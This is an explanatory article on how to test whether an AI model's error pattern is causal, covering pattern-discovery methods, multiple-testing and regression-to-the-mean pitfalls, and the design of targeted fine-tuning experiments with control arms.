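# Testing whether an error pattern is causal by fine-tuning on data drawn around it

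## What does it mean to say that an error pattern is causal?

An error pattern is a property of inputs that people can put into words, where an AI model fails more often on inputs with that property than on others. For example, a language model may get most school mathematics right but often fail at trigonometry, and a system that turns questions into database queries may handle all of them except those that join several tables. Evaluators look for such patterns because a single overall score hides them. When they find one, they tend to offer it as the explanation, saying that the model fails *because* these are trigonometry problems, or because it saw too little trigonometry in training.

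One way to check is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, after its main training, on a smaller and deliberately chosen dataset. If training on examples sampled around the pattern reduces those errors, and reduces them more than other training would, the explanation has passed a test that a table of scores could not provide. It is less clear which explanation has passed, since "because" can have at least four meanings here.

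### How evaluators find a pattern

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that call for trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

To find a contrast like that, the evaluator scores every item, groups the items, and flags the groups with low accuracy. Methods differ in how they group the items. In EvalTree, a language model reads each problem with its worked solution and writes a short phrase naming the skill the problem requires. Another program turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases of similar meaning close together. A clustering algorithm then splits the whole set into two to ten groups and keeps splitting each group, down towards single problems. A language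 model describes each group in words, and the result is a tree of skills, with the broadest at the top and the narrowest at the bottom.

The evaluator uses a statistical test to decide which groups of problems to flag as weak. Suppose a group has 40 problems, the model solved 18, and the evaluator counts a skill as weak if accuracy is below 60%. If the model's true accuracy were 60%, it would solve 18 or fewer about 4% of the time. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the group counts as weak. EvalTree also requires every sizeable subgroup to test as weak. Otherwise, it could flag all of algebra when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. The descriptions of the groups that meet both conditions form a weakness profile, which is a list of error patterns in plain language.

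There are shorter ways to find a pattern. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) covers one, which is to give a language model all the failed items and ask what they have in common. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cluster the failures after embedding each question together with a description of what went wrong. They argue that questions embedded alone cluster by topic, which groups different kinds of mistake together. They also give the model that writes the descriptions some nearby questions that the tested model got right, so that the description shows where the failures stop.

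All of these methods can find a pattern that would vanish on fresh items, because the strongest of many candidate patterns may arise by chance, as *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) warns. But if the gap is real, what has the evaluator learned?

### Four claims in one sentence

"Trigonometry explains these errors" can mean any of the following.

- **(a)** The property predicts errors. Learn that an item involves trigonometry, and you should expect lower accuracy on it.
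- **(b)** The property itself makes the model fail on an input. Take the trigonometry out of the item, leave everything else alone, and the model would be likelier to get it right.
- **(c)** Thin or faulty training data on the property produced the weakness. Had the model seen more or better trigonometry in its original training, it would not have this gap.
- **(d)** More data on the property would reduce the errors. Train the present model further on trigonometry, and it will make fewer mistakes there.

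A weakness profile supports only (a). Zeng and colleagues accordingly define a weakness as a capability on which the model performs poorly. Other papers move from (a) to stronger claims. The prompts in *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, show a language model some questions, wrong responses and correct answers and tell it to identify the "root cause" of each mistake. The result is a guess at (b), which the method then treats as a guide to (d). Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a set of failures with "a common error mechanism or underlying cause", but they find these sets by clustering, and they grant that a cluster can mix several mechanisms or reflect a spurious correlation. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object to letting an auxiliary model write the explanation, because nothing ties its words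 to the computation inside the model that failed.

It is easy to construct a case where (a) holds and (b) does not. Trigonometry problems might simply be longer. Here is an invented benchmark in which length does all the work:

| | Short problems solved | Long problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometry | 36 of 45 (80%) | 62 of 155 (40%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Combinations | 140 of 175 (80%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

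The right-hand column reproduces almost exactly the gap that Zeng and colleagues reported. But the model does equally well on both topics when the problems are the same length, and the 26-point gap arises only because most of the trigonometry problems are long. An evaluator who flagged trigonometry would have found a real pattern, but replacing the trigonometry with another topic at the same length would not improve the model's performance. Comparing problems of equal length reveals this only because someone thought to check length. Problems on one topic may also share diagrams, answer formats or phrasing, and an evaluator can't match problems on every feature.

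*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of the reverse. It studied a model that answers a question by picking out a stretch of a passage. Four of the ten experts in its user study independently suspected that "distractors" misled the model. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the model named a different person from the same paragraph. This explanation fitted 192 errors. But the model was right on 80% of the questions whose answer was a named entity, such as a person or a date, and on 79% of those where the passage also held other entities of the same type. The presence of a distractor therefore hardly predicted errors, and (a) came close to failing.

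Wu and colleagues then edited the 192 passages, replacing the wrong answer with a meaningless "#". The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases, moved to a different wrong answer in 29%, and chose the same stretch of text, now containing the "#", in 23%. For about half of these errors, (b) looks right even though (a) looked wrong. The 48% may slightly overstate the support for the hypothesis, since a model that has lost its first choice has to choose again and will sometimes pick the correct answer regardless of what caused the original error.

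*TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) found much the same with distractors in another task, naming the relation between two entities in a sentence. Over the whole test set, sentences with distractors had roughly average error rates. The models did worse than average on sentences that express a relation. Alt and colleagues suggest an explanation of type (c), that such sentences are rare in the training data because about 80% of the dataset is labelled "no relation", so the models lean towards that answer. This sounds plausible, but testing it would require rebalancing the training data and training again.

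### Interventions and causal effects

The difference between observing and intervening separates (a) from the other three claims. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), a chapter of a statistics textbook, illustrates it with ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather drives both. Days with low sales have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not reduce crime. When you look only at the days with low sales, you *condition* on sales, which means that you narrow your attention to some of the days and change nothing. If you close the shops, you *intervene* by setting sales yourself, so they no longer depend on the weather.

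The notation keeps the two apart. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability of outcome Y among the cases where X happens to equal 1. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability of Y if someone made X equal 1 everywhere. The average causal effect of X on Y is the difference between two interventions:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

Let Y = 1 stand for a correct answer. Claim (a) compares accuracy on trigonometry items with accuracy on other items, and there is no "do" in it anywhere. In (b) the experimenter sets a feature of the test item, as Wu and colleagues did with their "#". In (c) the thing to set is the original training data. In (d) it is the data for some further training, and the effect is accuracy on trigonometry after training on trigonometry, minus accuracy on trigonometry after the same amount of training on something else. Each of these is a causal effect in the full sense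 of the term, and they are effects of different causes. (*RESCUE* (2026) uses "causal" in yet another sense, for internal components of a model whose removal changes a recurring error.)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also assume that an intervention has no side effects, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. This assumption is hard to meet with training data, because adding trigonometry problems also introduces their particular lengths, answer formats and solution styles. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to training data and note that a property can have a causal effect on a model's behavior without being its sole cause, and that the behavior may remain when the property is removed.

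Their work also shows what a direct test of (c) involves. They take a model whose developers saved copies during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. They find the documents that might affect some behavior, edit them, restart training from the copy saved just before it reached those documents, and compare the retrained model with the original. For example, to test whether a model knows the capital of France because "Paris" and "France" often appear in the same document, one would break up those pairings and repeat that stretch of training.

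Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, ranks causal questions on three levels: what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened had things gone otherwise. He argues that experiments alone cannot settle questions on the third level, because nobody can give a patient a drug and then rerun the same patient without it. We can very nearly do this with a model by retraining it, but that takes the original data, saved copies of the model and the computing budget. Outsiders seldom have these for a commercial model, but they can often fine-tune it.

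### What fine-tuning can reach

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps and fine-tuning adjusts further. To save memory, many experimenters keep the original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter, which is a compact correction added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a rank-16 adapter adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

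Each run also involves chance, because the order of the examples and the adapter's starting values are random. A number called the seed fixes both, and two runs that differ only in their seed will usually end with slightly different scores. Real examples of a narrow pattern can be scarce, so the training examples are often synthetic data, meaning that another language model wrote them on request. Experimenters need to measure the result on held-out items, which they did not use in training or in the search for the pattern. The held-out items that have the property in question form the target slice.

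An experimenter who fine-tunes a model on trigonometry and then scores it on the target slice carries out the action that (d) describes, so the test is direct if the comparison is fair. Zeng and colleagues ran a test of this general kind when they trained models on synthetic data written around their weakness profiles.

The same result is only indirect evidence about (c). Just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a shortage of aspirin, further training may help for reasons unrelated to what the original data lacked.

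About (b) it says little. Go back to the invented benchmark where only length matters, and fine-tune that model on trigonometry. The new problems run long as well, so the model gets practice at long problems and its trigonometry score goes up, although trigonometry never caused a single failure. (Its score on long combinations problems ought to go up too, which is a clue worth looking for.)

### Who needs which claim

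Someone with a budget for training data needs only (d). If trigonometry examples reduce trigonometry errors by more than the same number of other examples would, they are worth buying, whatever the mechanism. A team that only wants to send risky questions to a human needs only (a). Readers of a failure report need (b) and (c) because they are trying to judge whether the report has correctly identified what is wrong with the model. They should first ask whether the fault lies in the model at all.

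An error pattern sometimes comes from mistakes in the test labels. Alt and colleagues asked trained annotators to recheck the test sentences that at least half of 49 models had got wrong. The annotators changed the label on 49.9% of them, against 8.9% in a comparison group of easy sentences. With the corrected labels, the models' average F1, a combined measure of missed relations and false alarms, rose from 62.1 to 70.1 without any change to the models. An error pattern found using the old labels would have partly reflected the original crowd workers' mistakes.

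Sometimes the judges cause the error pattern. Zeng and colleagues also built a skill tree for Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On a group of requests described as being about inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two far weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who took the low ranking for a weakness and fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers that win such votes would probably raise its ranking. Claim (d) would then be true, but the model would have learned to comply with toxic requests.

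## Could the pattern be a product of chance and selection?

An error pattern can be spurious even when every label is correct and every judge is fair. An evaluator who searches hundreds of groups for low scores will find some by luck, whatever the model is like. Fine-tuning on such a group can't test an explanation, since there is nothing to explain. It can still give a convincing false result, because the group's score will probably rise at the next measurement even without training.

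### The lowest of 200 scores

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 test items into 200 groups of 50, and the model's true accuracy (the share it would solve given endless items) is 70% in every group. There is then no pattern to find. The model will average 35 correct items per group, but the count will vary with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.7 × 0.3), which is about 3.2 items or 6.5 percentage points.

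For any single group, the chance of 26 or fewer correct answers is about 0.56%. With 200 groups, the chance that at least one scores that low is 1 − (1 − 0.0056)²⁰⁰, or about 67%. On average, chance alone produces a lowest group score of about 52% and a highest of about 87%, so an evaluator would be wrong to report these as a weakness and a strength.

Smaller groups make this worse. With 20 items per group, the standard deviation grows to 10 points, so a search for the lowest scores will tend to find small groups. Chung, Kraska and colleagues gave this as a reason to look for groups that are large as well as low-scoring in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018).

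Testing each group for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem by itself. At the usual 5% level, a test against 70% accuracy flags any group with 29 or fewer correct answers, and about ten of the 200 groups will fall in that range by chance. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests at this level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a search may cover thousands of groups.

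### Correcting for the number of tests

The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 groups, the threshold for each is 0.025%, so the evaluator flags a group only if the model solves 22 or fewer of its 50 items. This makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. A group whose true accuracy was 55%, a real gap of 15 points, would be flagged only about 8% of the time.

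Bonferroni limits the chance of reporting even one false pattern. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits only the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported patterns that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole search. It uses each pattern's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the property had nothing to do with the errors. The evaluator picks a limit q for the false discovery rate, ranks the L p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no more than q × r / L. All patterns up to that rank pass.

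With ten candidate patterns and q = 10%, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.038, and the other six are above 0.2, the first four pass. The third is above its threshold of 0.03, but it still passes because the fourth is below its threshold of 0.04. Bonferroni at the same 10% would keep only the first. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of dependence.

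EvalTree, the skill-tree method from the previous section, makes neither correction. It runs its binomial test at every node of the tree, at the 5% level, and Zeng and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate overall. They leave it to the user to account for this when choosing the accuracy threshold. A lower threshold makes the method stricter, but the user still doesn't know what share of the flagged skills were flagged wrongly.

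The rule that every sizeable subgroup must also test as weak gives broad skills some protection against being flagged by chance, since several subgroups would all have to score low by luck. Narrow skills get less protection, because the rule ignores subgroups of fewer than 20 problems and the method can flag a node with as few as five. If the threshold is 60%, a five-problem node counts as weak only when the model fails all five. A model whose true accuracy is 60% will do that about 1% of the time, and a tree built on thousands of problems can have many nodes this small.

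Zeng and colleagues checked the flagged skills on held-out problems. They placed each new problem in the tree by the similarity of its skill description, then scored the model on all the problems that landed in weak nodes. Accuracy there was generally below the threshold, and it fell as they lowered the threshold. So the flagged skills are not all flukes. But the check pools the weak nodes, so it doesn't show whether any particular flagged skill is a real weakness, and a fine-tuning experiment may well test only one.

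### Scores that rise without training

The group that scored 52% had a true accuracy of 70%, so the best guess for the same model's score on 50 new items of the same kind is 70%. If someone had fine-tuned the model between the two tests, its score would appear to have risen 18 points because of the training, even if the training had no effect.

This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. It affects real patterns too. Suppose the groups' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about the same as the variation due to luck. About half of any measured shortfall is then real, so a group that scored 52%, 18 points below average, should score around 61% next time, 9 points below average.

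Medical researchers know this problem well because people tend to enrol in a treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that in studies without a control group, readers are likely to mistake changes caused by regression to the mean for a real treatment effect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends detecting this effect by looking at a period when nobody intervened or at a control group. An evaluator can do the same with models by scoring the untrained model on fresh items and by training a second copy on something else.

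Retesting on the original items does not avoid this problem. Almost any further training changes some of a model's answers, and on an item that the model got wrong, a change in the score can only be an improvement. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two successive versions of a small Llama model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version scored only 1.6 points higher overall. Yet among the questions that the older version had answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, the newer one did reliably better on 163 and worse on none. Among those that the older version had got right at least eight times, the newer one did worse on 105 and better on none.

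Anyone who had looked only at the old version's failures would have concluded that the update repaired them. Some of this apparent improvement is arithmetic, since a score of zero can't fall. Cacioli also argues that regression to the mean explains only part of the change, because the Llama update did worse in physics while an update to another model family, Qwen, did worse in law.

The remedy is to look for patterns on discovery items, train on other examples, and measure the effect on test items used for neither. Zeng and colleagues split MATH this way, using 4,000 problems to find weaknesses and 1,000 for testing.

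Confirming the pattern requires a further set of items, separate from the test items. If an evaluator scored the untrained model on the test items and went ahead only with patterns on which it still did poorly, this would select for low baseline scores, which would again tend to rise on retesting even if the training had no effect.

### JANUS: decoys and a holdout check

Repantis and colleagues build several of these precautions into a procedure called JANUS. It runs as follows.

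1. The auditor fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, before looking at the errors on the items under audit. The auditor also splits those items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, the auditor computes the *lift* on the discovery set: the error rate among items with the property, minus the error rate among items without it.
3. The auditor makes decoys. A decoy is a copy of a property with its yes/no labels shuffled at random across the items, so that it marks the same number of items but means nothing. Its lift shows what chance can do.
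4. The auditor sets a threshold for the size of the lift by comparing how many real properties and how many decoys would pass it.
5. The auditor recomputes the lift of each surviving property on the holdout set. The property counts as confirmed if both groups still have enough items, the lift points the same way, and it is at least ten percentage points.

The fourth step uses a formula. With L real properties and K decoys, let R be the number of real properties whose lift reaches the threshold and D the number of decoys that do. The estimated false share of the selected properties is

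(L / K) × D / R

and JANUS takes the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%. For instance, suppose that 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys reach some threshold. The decoys pass at a rate of 5%, so chance alone should push about 0.5 of the 10 real properties through, and 0.5 out of 6 is about 8%. That threshold is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a task with a built-in difficulty. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables, which took one lookup in some questions and three in others. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

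| Property | Lift on discovery items (points) | Lift on holdout items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusable rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of tables | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six properties involve the long chain, so they amount to one pattern described in several ways. The model made fewer errors on questions with the sixth property. The three largest lifts shrank on the holdout items and the three smallest grew, as expected from regression to the mean, but the properties overlap too much to count as six independent cases.

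JANUS confirmed no properties on two public benchmarks. None of 7 properties passed even the discovery stage on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and none of 41 passed it on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of properties for high error rates, did report groups on both. Its groups had error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue, where the model's overall error rate was 44%, and 85–93% on LongBench v2, where the overall rate was 51%. SliceLine searched a somewhat different set of candidates, so the two methods' results aren't directly comparable, but its results show that an unconfirmed group can have an error rate far above the overall rate.

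In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the other questions on the discovery items (p = 0.008). That difference would be significant if it were the only one tested, but it was one of 34 candidates and was not significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The gap was 5 points on the holdout items.

The benchmarks could still contain real patterns. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points for MuSiQue and 46 for LongBench v2. Whether an audit can detect a moderate pattern depends largely on the number of test items.

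Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS, which uses the decoys, with Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% limit. Both methods selected the same six properties on the table task and none on the benchmarks. The researchers then shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found was false, and counted how often each method reported one. Before the holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg reported a false pattern in 5–7% of the trials and JANUS in 10–23%. After the check, the rates were 1.4–1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg and 2.6–8.5% for JANUS.

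JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had 41 properties and only 100 decoys. Each decoy then stands for 0.41 false patterns, so a lone property can pass only if it beats every decoy. When no pattern is real, each of the 141 properties and decoys has about the same chance of scoring highest, so one of the properties comes out on top about 29% of the time. The simulated figure is a little lower, probably because of ties and overlap among the properties. Raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut false discoveries from 22.6% to 9.8%, and false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. Since Benjamini–Hochberg did better without any decoys, an evaluator with a fixed list of properties has little reason to prefer JANUS's threshold. The fixed list and the holdout check are worth keeping with either method.

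A confirmed pattern is still only a claim of type (a), that the property predicts errors.

### Do search methods find the real patterns?

Some models do have large, real error patterns. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* used groups that people had already labelled, so the groups were not invented after seeing the errors. One dataset, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school problems sorted under 49 curriculum standards. A group counted as error-prone if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-4o had one such group, which held 11.2% of all its errors, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which held 37.6%. On the mathematics part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, every subject met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, which is better evidence of a general weakness in mathematics than of a weakness in any one subject.

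The study then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these known groups. A language model rated how well the best description from each method matched each group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Showing a language model all the failures and asking what they shared often scored between 3 and 4, and reached 4.5 at best. IntegrAI, which clusters the items first, never scored above 3.25. A manual check suggested that descriptions rated 4 were detailed enough to use, while those rated 3 often left out something important. A fine-tuning dataset built on an incomplete description would miss part of the intended pattern.

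These ratings measure only whether a method finds the known groups. They don't penalize it for also reporting false patterns, which appear to be the larger problem. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search other models for patterns of behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The searching models judged what counted as a finding without a statistical test. The researchers then retested each finding on 100 new queries and estimated that roughly 40% to 95% were false, depending on the search method. Most of these patterns were habits rather than errors, but the searching models generalize from a few examples in the same way when they explain failures.

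Madras and colleagues then used half of the queries to search for patterns and the other half to test what the search found. To the test results they applied a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that works however the tests depend on one another. The share of discoveries that were false fell to around their 10% target, but they made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a team about to fine-tune, because a false pattern wastes a whole set of training runs, while the next search can still find a pattern that was missed.

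## How is the fine-tuning test set up?

Once a pattern has held up on fresh items, an experimenter can test whether training on it reduces the errors. The test has five steps:

1. State the pattern and predict what targeted training will do.
2. Sample training data around the pattern.
3. Build control datasets that differ from the targeted one in known ways.
4. Train copies of the model on each dataset, with the same budget and settings.
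5. Test every copy on the target slice, on related items and on unrelated items.

An *arm* of the experiment is the set of training runs that share one data recipe. The *targeted arm* trains on data sampled around the pattern. A *matched control arm* trains on the same amount of data, in the same format and from the same source, but chosen without using the pattern.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to judge experiments like this. Statistical validity means that a measured difference isn't just noise. Internal validity means that the treatment caused the difference, and most of the control arms below exist to protect this. External validity means that the effect would carry over to the model and training recipe that people care about. Construct validity means that the treatment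 and the measurement match the concepts in the question. A "trigonometry" dataset that mostly gives practice at long problems would lack construct validity.

Construct validity also limits what fine-tuning can show about a model's original training. König and colleagues call fine-tuning a "proxy treatment", a substitute for retraining the model from scratch that takes less compute. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times to study how much it memorizes, even though it might see each document only once in pretraining. This tends to overestimate how much private data the model leaks.

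### Stating the pattern and the prediction

The experimenter uses the description of the pattern both to choose training data and to pick out the target slice, so it has to be precise enough to sort new items. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each problem with its solution and a description of a skill, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether the key steps required that skill. If the experimenter fixes a rule like this before training, they can't later redefine the slice to fit the items that happened to improve.

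The prediction should specify the arms being compared, the test items and the size of the expected difference. For trigonometry, the prediction might be that the targeted arm will beat the matched control by at least 3 points on the target slice, and by less on other problems. There should also be predictions for rival explanations. If length causes the errors, as in the invented benchmark in the first section, then training on trigonometry should improve accuracy on long combinations problems about as much as on trigonometry problems, and training on long combinations problems should improve accuracy on trigonometry.

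It also helps to decide in advance how to interpret the result. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, Dobhal and Singh (2026) compared ways to allocate a budget of synthetic training images. They counted a difference between two arms as real only if it exceeded twice the spread between seeds and had the same sign for every seed. If a difference was large enough but its sign varied between seeds, they reported it as inconclusive rather than adding seeds until it resolved.

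### Sampling data around the pattern

**Retrieving similar examples.** The experimenter takes some items that have the property, embeds them and a large pool of candidates, and picks the candidates closest to each item until the training set is full. This takes little compute, and the examples can be real. But an example can be close to those items without helping the model learn to handle them.

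In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by distance from a target task and trained Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each band. They then measured each model's loss on the task, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the correct answers. Distance measured with ordinary text embeddings predicted the loss poorly. On the MMLU-Pro exam, training on the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

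Distance predicted the loss much better when each example was represented by its gradient, roughly the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. Choosing data by gradient distance may be a good way to improve a model, but it suits this test badly because it picks whatever seems likely to reduce the loss on the target items, whether or not that has anything to do with trigonometry. A gain would then show that the chosen data helped, but not that the description of the pattern was right.

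Matching on words can retrieve documents that lack the intended property. When Nadkarni and colleagues looked for documents that mention both entities in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", only a fraction of the matches contained the information needed to answer the question. Whatever the retrieval method, the experimenter should read a sample of the results and count how many have the property.

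For each new training problem, Zeng and colleagues picked a weakness at random from the profile. They gave GPT-4o mini the weakness's description and five example problems, and asked it to write a new problem without copying or paraphrasing the examples. GPT-4o mini then solved each new problem in a separate request. For the generic arm, the description was "general mathematical reasoning" with a list of school topics.

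*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with weaknesses in finance and law. It generates 40 prompts for each weakness and shows the generating model descriptions of neighboring skills so that the model doesn't write prompts for those skills instead.

The generating model may write problems that fit the description but don't resemble the ones the tested model fails, for example because they are too easy. Targeted problems may also be harder than generic ones, as well as different in topic. Zeng and colleagues drew the five examples for a targeted problem from the weak group itself, and weak groups probably contain harder problems than average.

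**Perturbing failed items** means starting from a recorded failure and changing its numbers, names or wording. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), which presents a method for improving prompts, gives an example from the question set HotPotQA. The model identified the right actor but returned an alias instead of the form of his name that the question required. The method generated four variants of the question, one of which kept the actor and the clues about his Emmy awards but explicitly asked for his professional name.

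This last variant is a boundary case, which shows where the correction should stop applying. For trigonometry, one might include triangle problems that look as if they need the law of cosines but can be solved directly with the Pythagorean theorem. Without them, a model could learn to apply the law of cosines everywhere, which would improve its score on the slice but make it worse at geometry in general.

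### Near-copies and borrowed answers

Variants of failed items can easily be near-copies of test items, but the other two methods also carry this risk. Keeping the test items out of the training set isn't enough to prevent it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied semantic duplicates, training examples with the same content as a test item in different words. Standard checks for overlapping text miss these duplicates.

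Fine-tuning models on such duplicates also raised scores on other items from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training data. Scores on related benchmarks did not rise, and training on examples that only had similar embeddings produced no such gain. So if a few paraphrased test items get into the targeted dataset, the whole target slice may improve, and the result will look like real progress on the pattern.

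Dobhal and Singh found that 50 of the 76 images in CHAMELEON, a standard test set of camouflaged animals, also appeared in common training sets. The usual check, which compares files byte by byte, missed all of them because the copies were saved in a different format. However, the models did no better on the copied images. Gupta and colleagues filter their generated prompts by the share of words that two prompts have in common, which catches light edits but can miss a thorough paraphrase. A safer approach is to have a person or a language model compare each training example with the test items closest to it in meaning, and to include test items from another source.

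Another problem arises if a stronger model writes the answers. The tested model can then learn much more from them than how to handle the pattern, including how to lay out a solution, when to check a step and how to present the result.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained only on worked solutions that ended in a wrong answer averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, 3.2 points below one trained on correct solutions. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the solutions lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Changing the structure, such as by shuffling or deleting steps, lowered it far more. A model that learns how to structure a solution could improve on any topic, including trigonometry.

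Zeng and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues each use a single model to write the answers for all their arms. This makes the arms comparable, but the answers can still be wrong. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the solutions for Zeng and colleagues, is weak at trigonometry, so an arm targeting that topic could contain many wrong solutions, while a generic arm would contain fewer.

### What each control arm rules out

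*Maya a1* (2026) shows how much of a gain can come from something other than the intended treatment. The model in the study picks from a list of options and sometimes changes its choice when their order changes. Fine-tuning on 2,818 examples, with the options reshuffled on every pass, cut the rate of such changes from 25.8% to 7.2%. Fine-tuning on the same examples without the reshuffling cut it to 11.4%, so the reshuffling accounts for only 4.2 points of the 18.6-point improvement.

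Different control arms rule out different explanations of a gain:

| Arm | Training data | If the targeted arm does better, this is not the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | The score would have risen anyway on new items |
| Generic | General problems, equal in number and format | Any training of this kind helps |
| Random | A random draw from the pool that supplied the targeted data | Any data from this source helps |
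| Wrong pattern | An equally narrow set on a different or false pattern | Any narrow dataset helps |
| Scrambled answers | The targeted questions with uninformative answers | Seeing the questions and the answer format helps |

**The no-training arm** adds no fine-tuning runs, yet Nayak and colleagues note that papers on data selection often omit it. Without it, an experimenter can rank several datasets and not notice that all of them made the model worse. Even the best selection methods Nayak and colleagues tested sometimes failed to improve on the model without fine-tuning.

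One arm of the test trains on **random data from the same pool**. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) illustrates why this arm matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had 62,562 worked examples for teaching a model to reason in Greek. They scored each one for signs of genuine reasoning, such as trying an idea and backtracking, and trained on the 15,607 with the highest scores. Before running the comparison, they predicted that these examples would beat 15,607 randomly drawn ones by more than 2 points.

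The model trained on the selected quarter of the data scored 69.5, the same as the model trained on all 62,562 examples. A model trained on a random quarter scored 69.0, so the selection made little difference. Without the model trained on random examples, the results could have suggested that careful selection had found the valuable quarter of the data.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had drawn a similar conclusion earlier, when smaller versions of their dataset seemed to do better. But those versions differed in source as well as size. Their selection rule was based on the quality of the reasoning rather than an error pattern, but the same mistake is possible with either. The half-point difference means they had no evidence for the predicted benefit, but it doesn't prove that selection is useless, since changing the seed alone moved scores by up to 7.7 points in another of their experiments.

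A random draw will usually contain some examples of the pattern. If 5% of the pool is trigonometry, a random set of 1,000 includes about 50 trigonometry problems. The comparison then measures the effect of going from 50 trigonometry problems to 1,000, which may be smaller than the effect of going from none to 1,000. Gupta and colleagues build a similar random comparison set by picking seed prompts at random from the whole domain and sending them through the same generating model. This controls for the benefit of extra synthetic data about finance or law.

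**A different or false pattern.** A targeted dataset differs from a random one both in covering the suspected error pattern and in being narrow. Dobhal and Singh designed a test to separate these two differences, using models that outline camouflaged animals in photographs. They sorted unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters and, in the targeted arm, gave most of 1,000 synthetic images to the clusters where the model was least certain. A second arm kept the same uneven split but assigned the shares to clusters at random. A third reversed the order, giving most of the images to the clusters where the model was already most certain.

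On their main measure, the targeted arm didn't clearly beat a random spread of images. For one of two model designs, it did beat the random spread on how accurately the model traced the animals' edges, but the reversed arm did so by almost the same amount. With only a random arm for comparison, they would have attributed the improvement to where the data was aimed, when it came from concentrating the data. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but the experimental design is worth copying.

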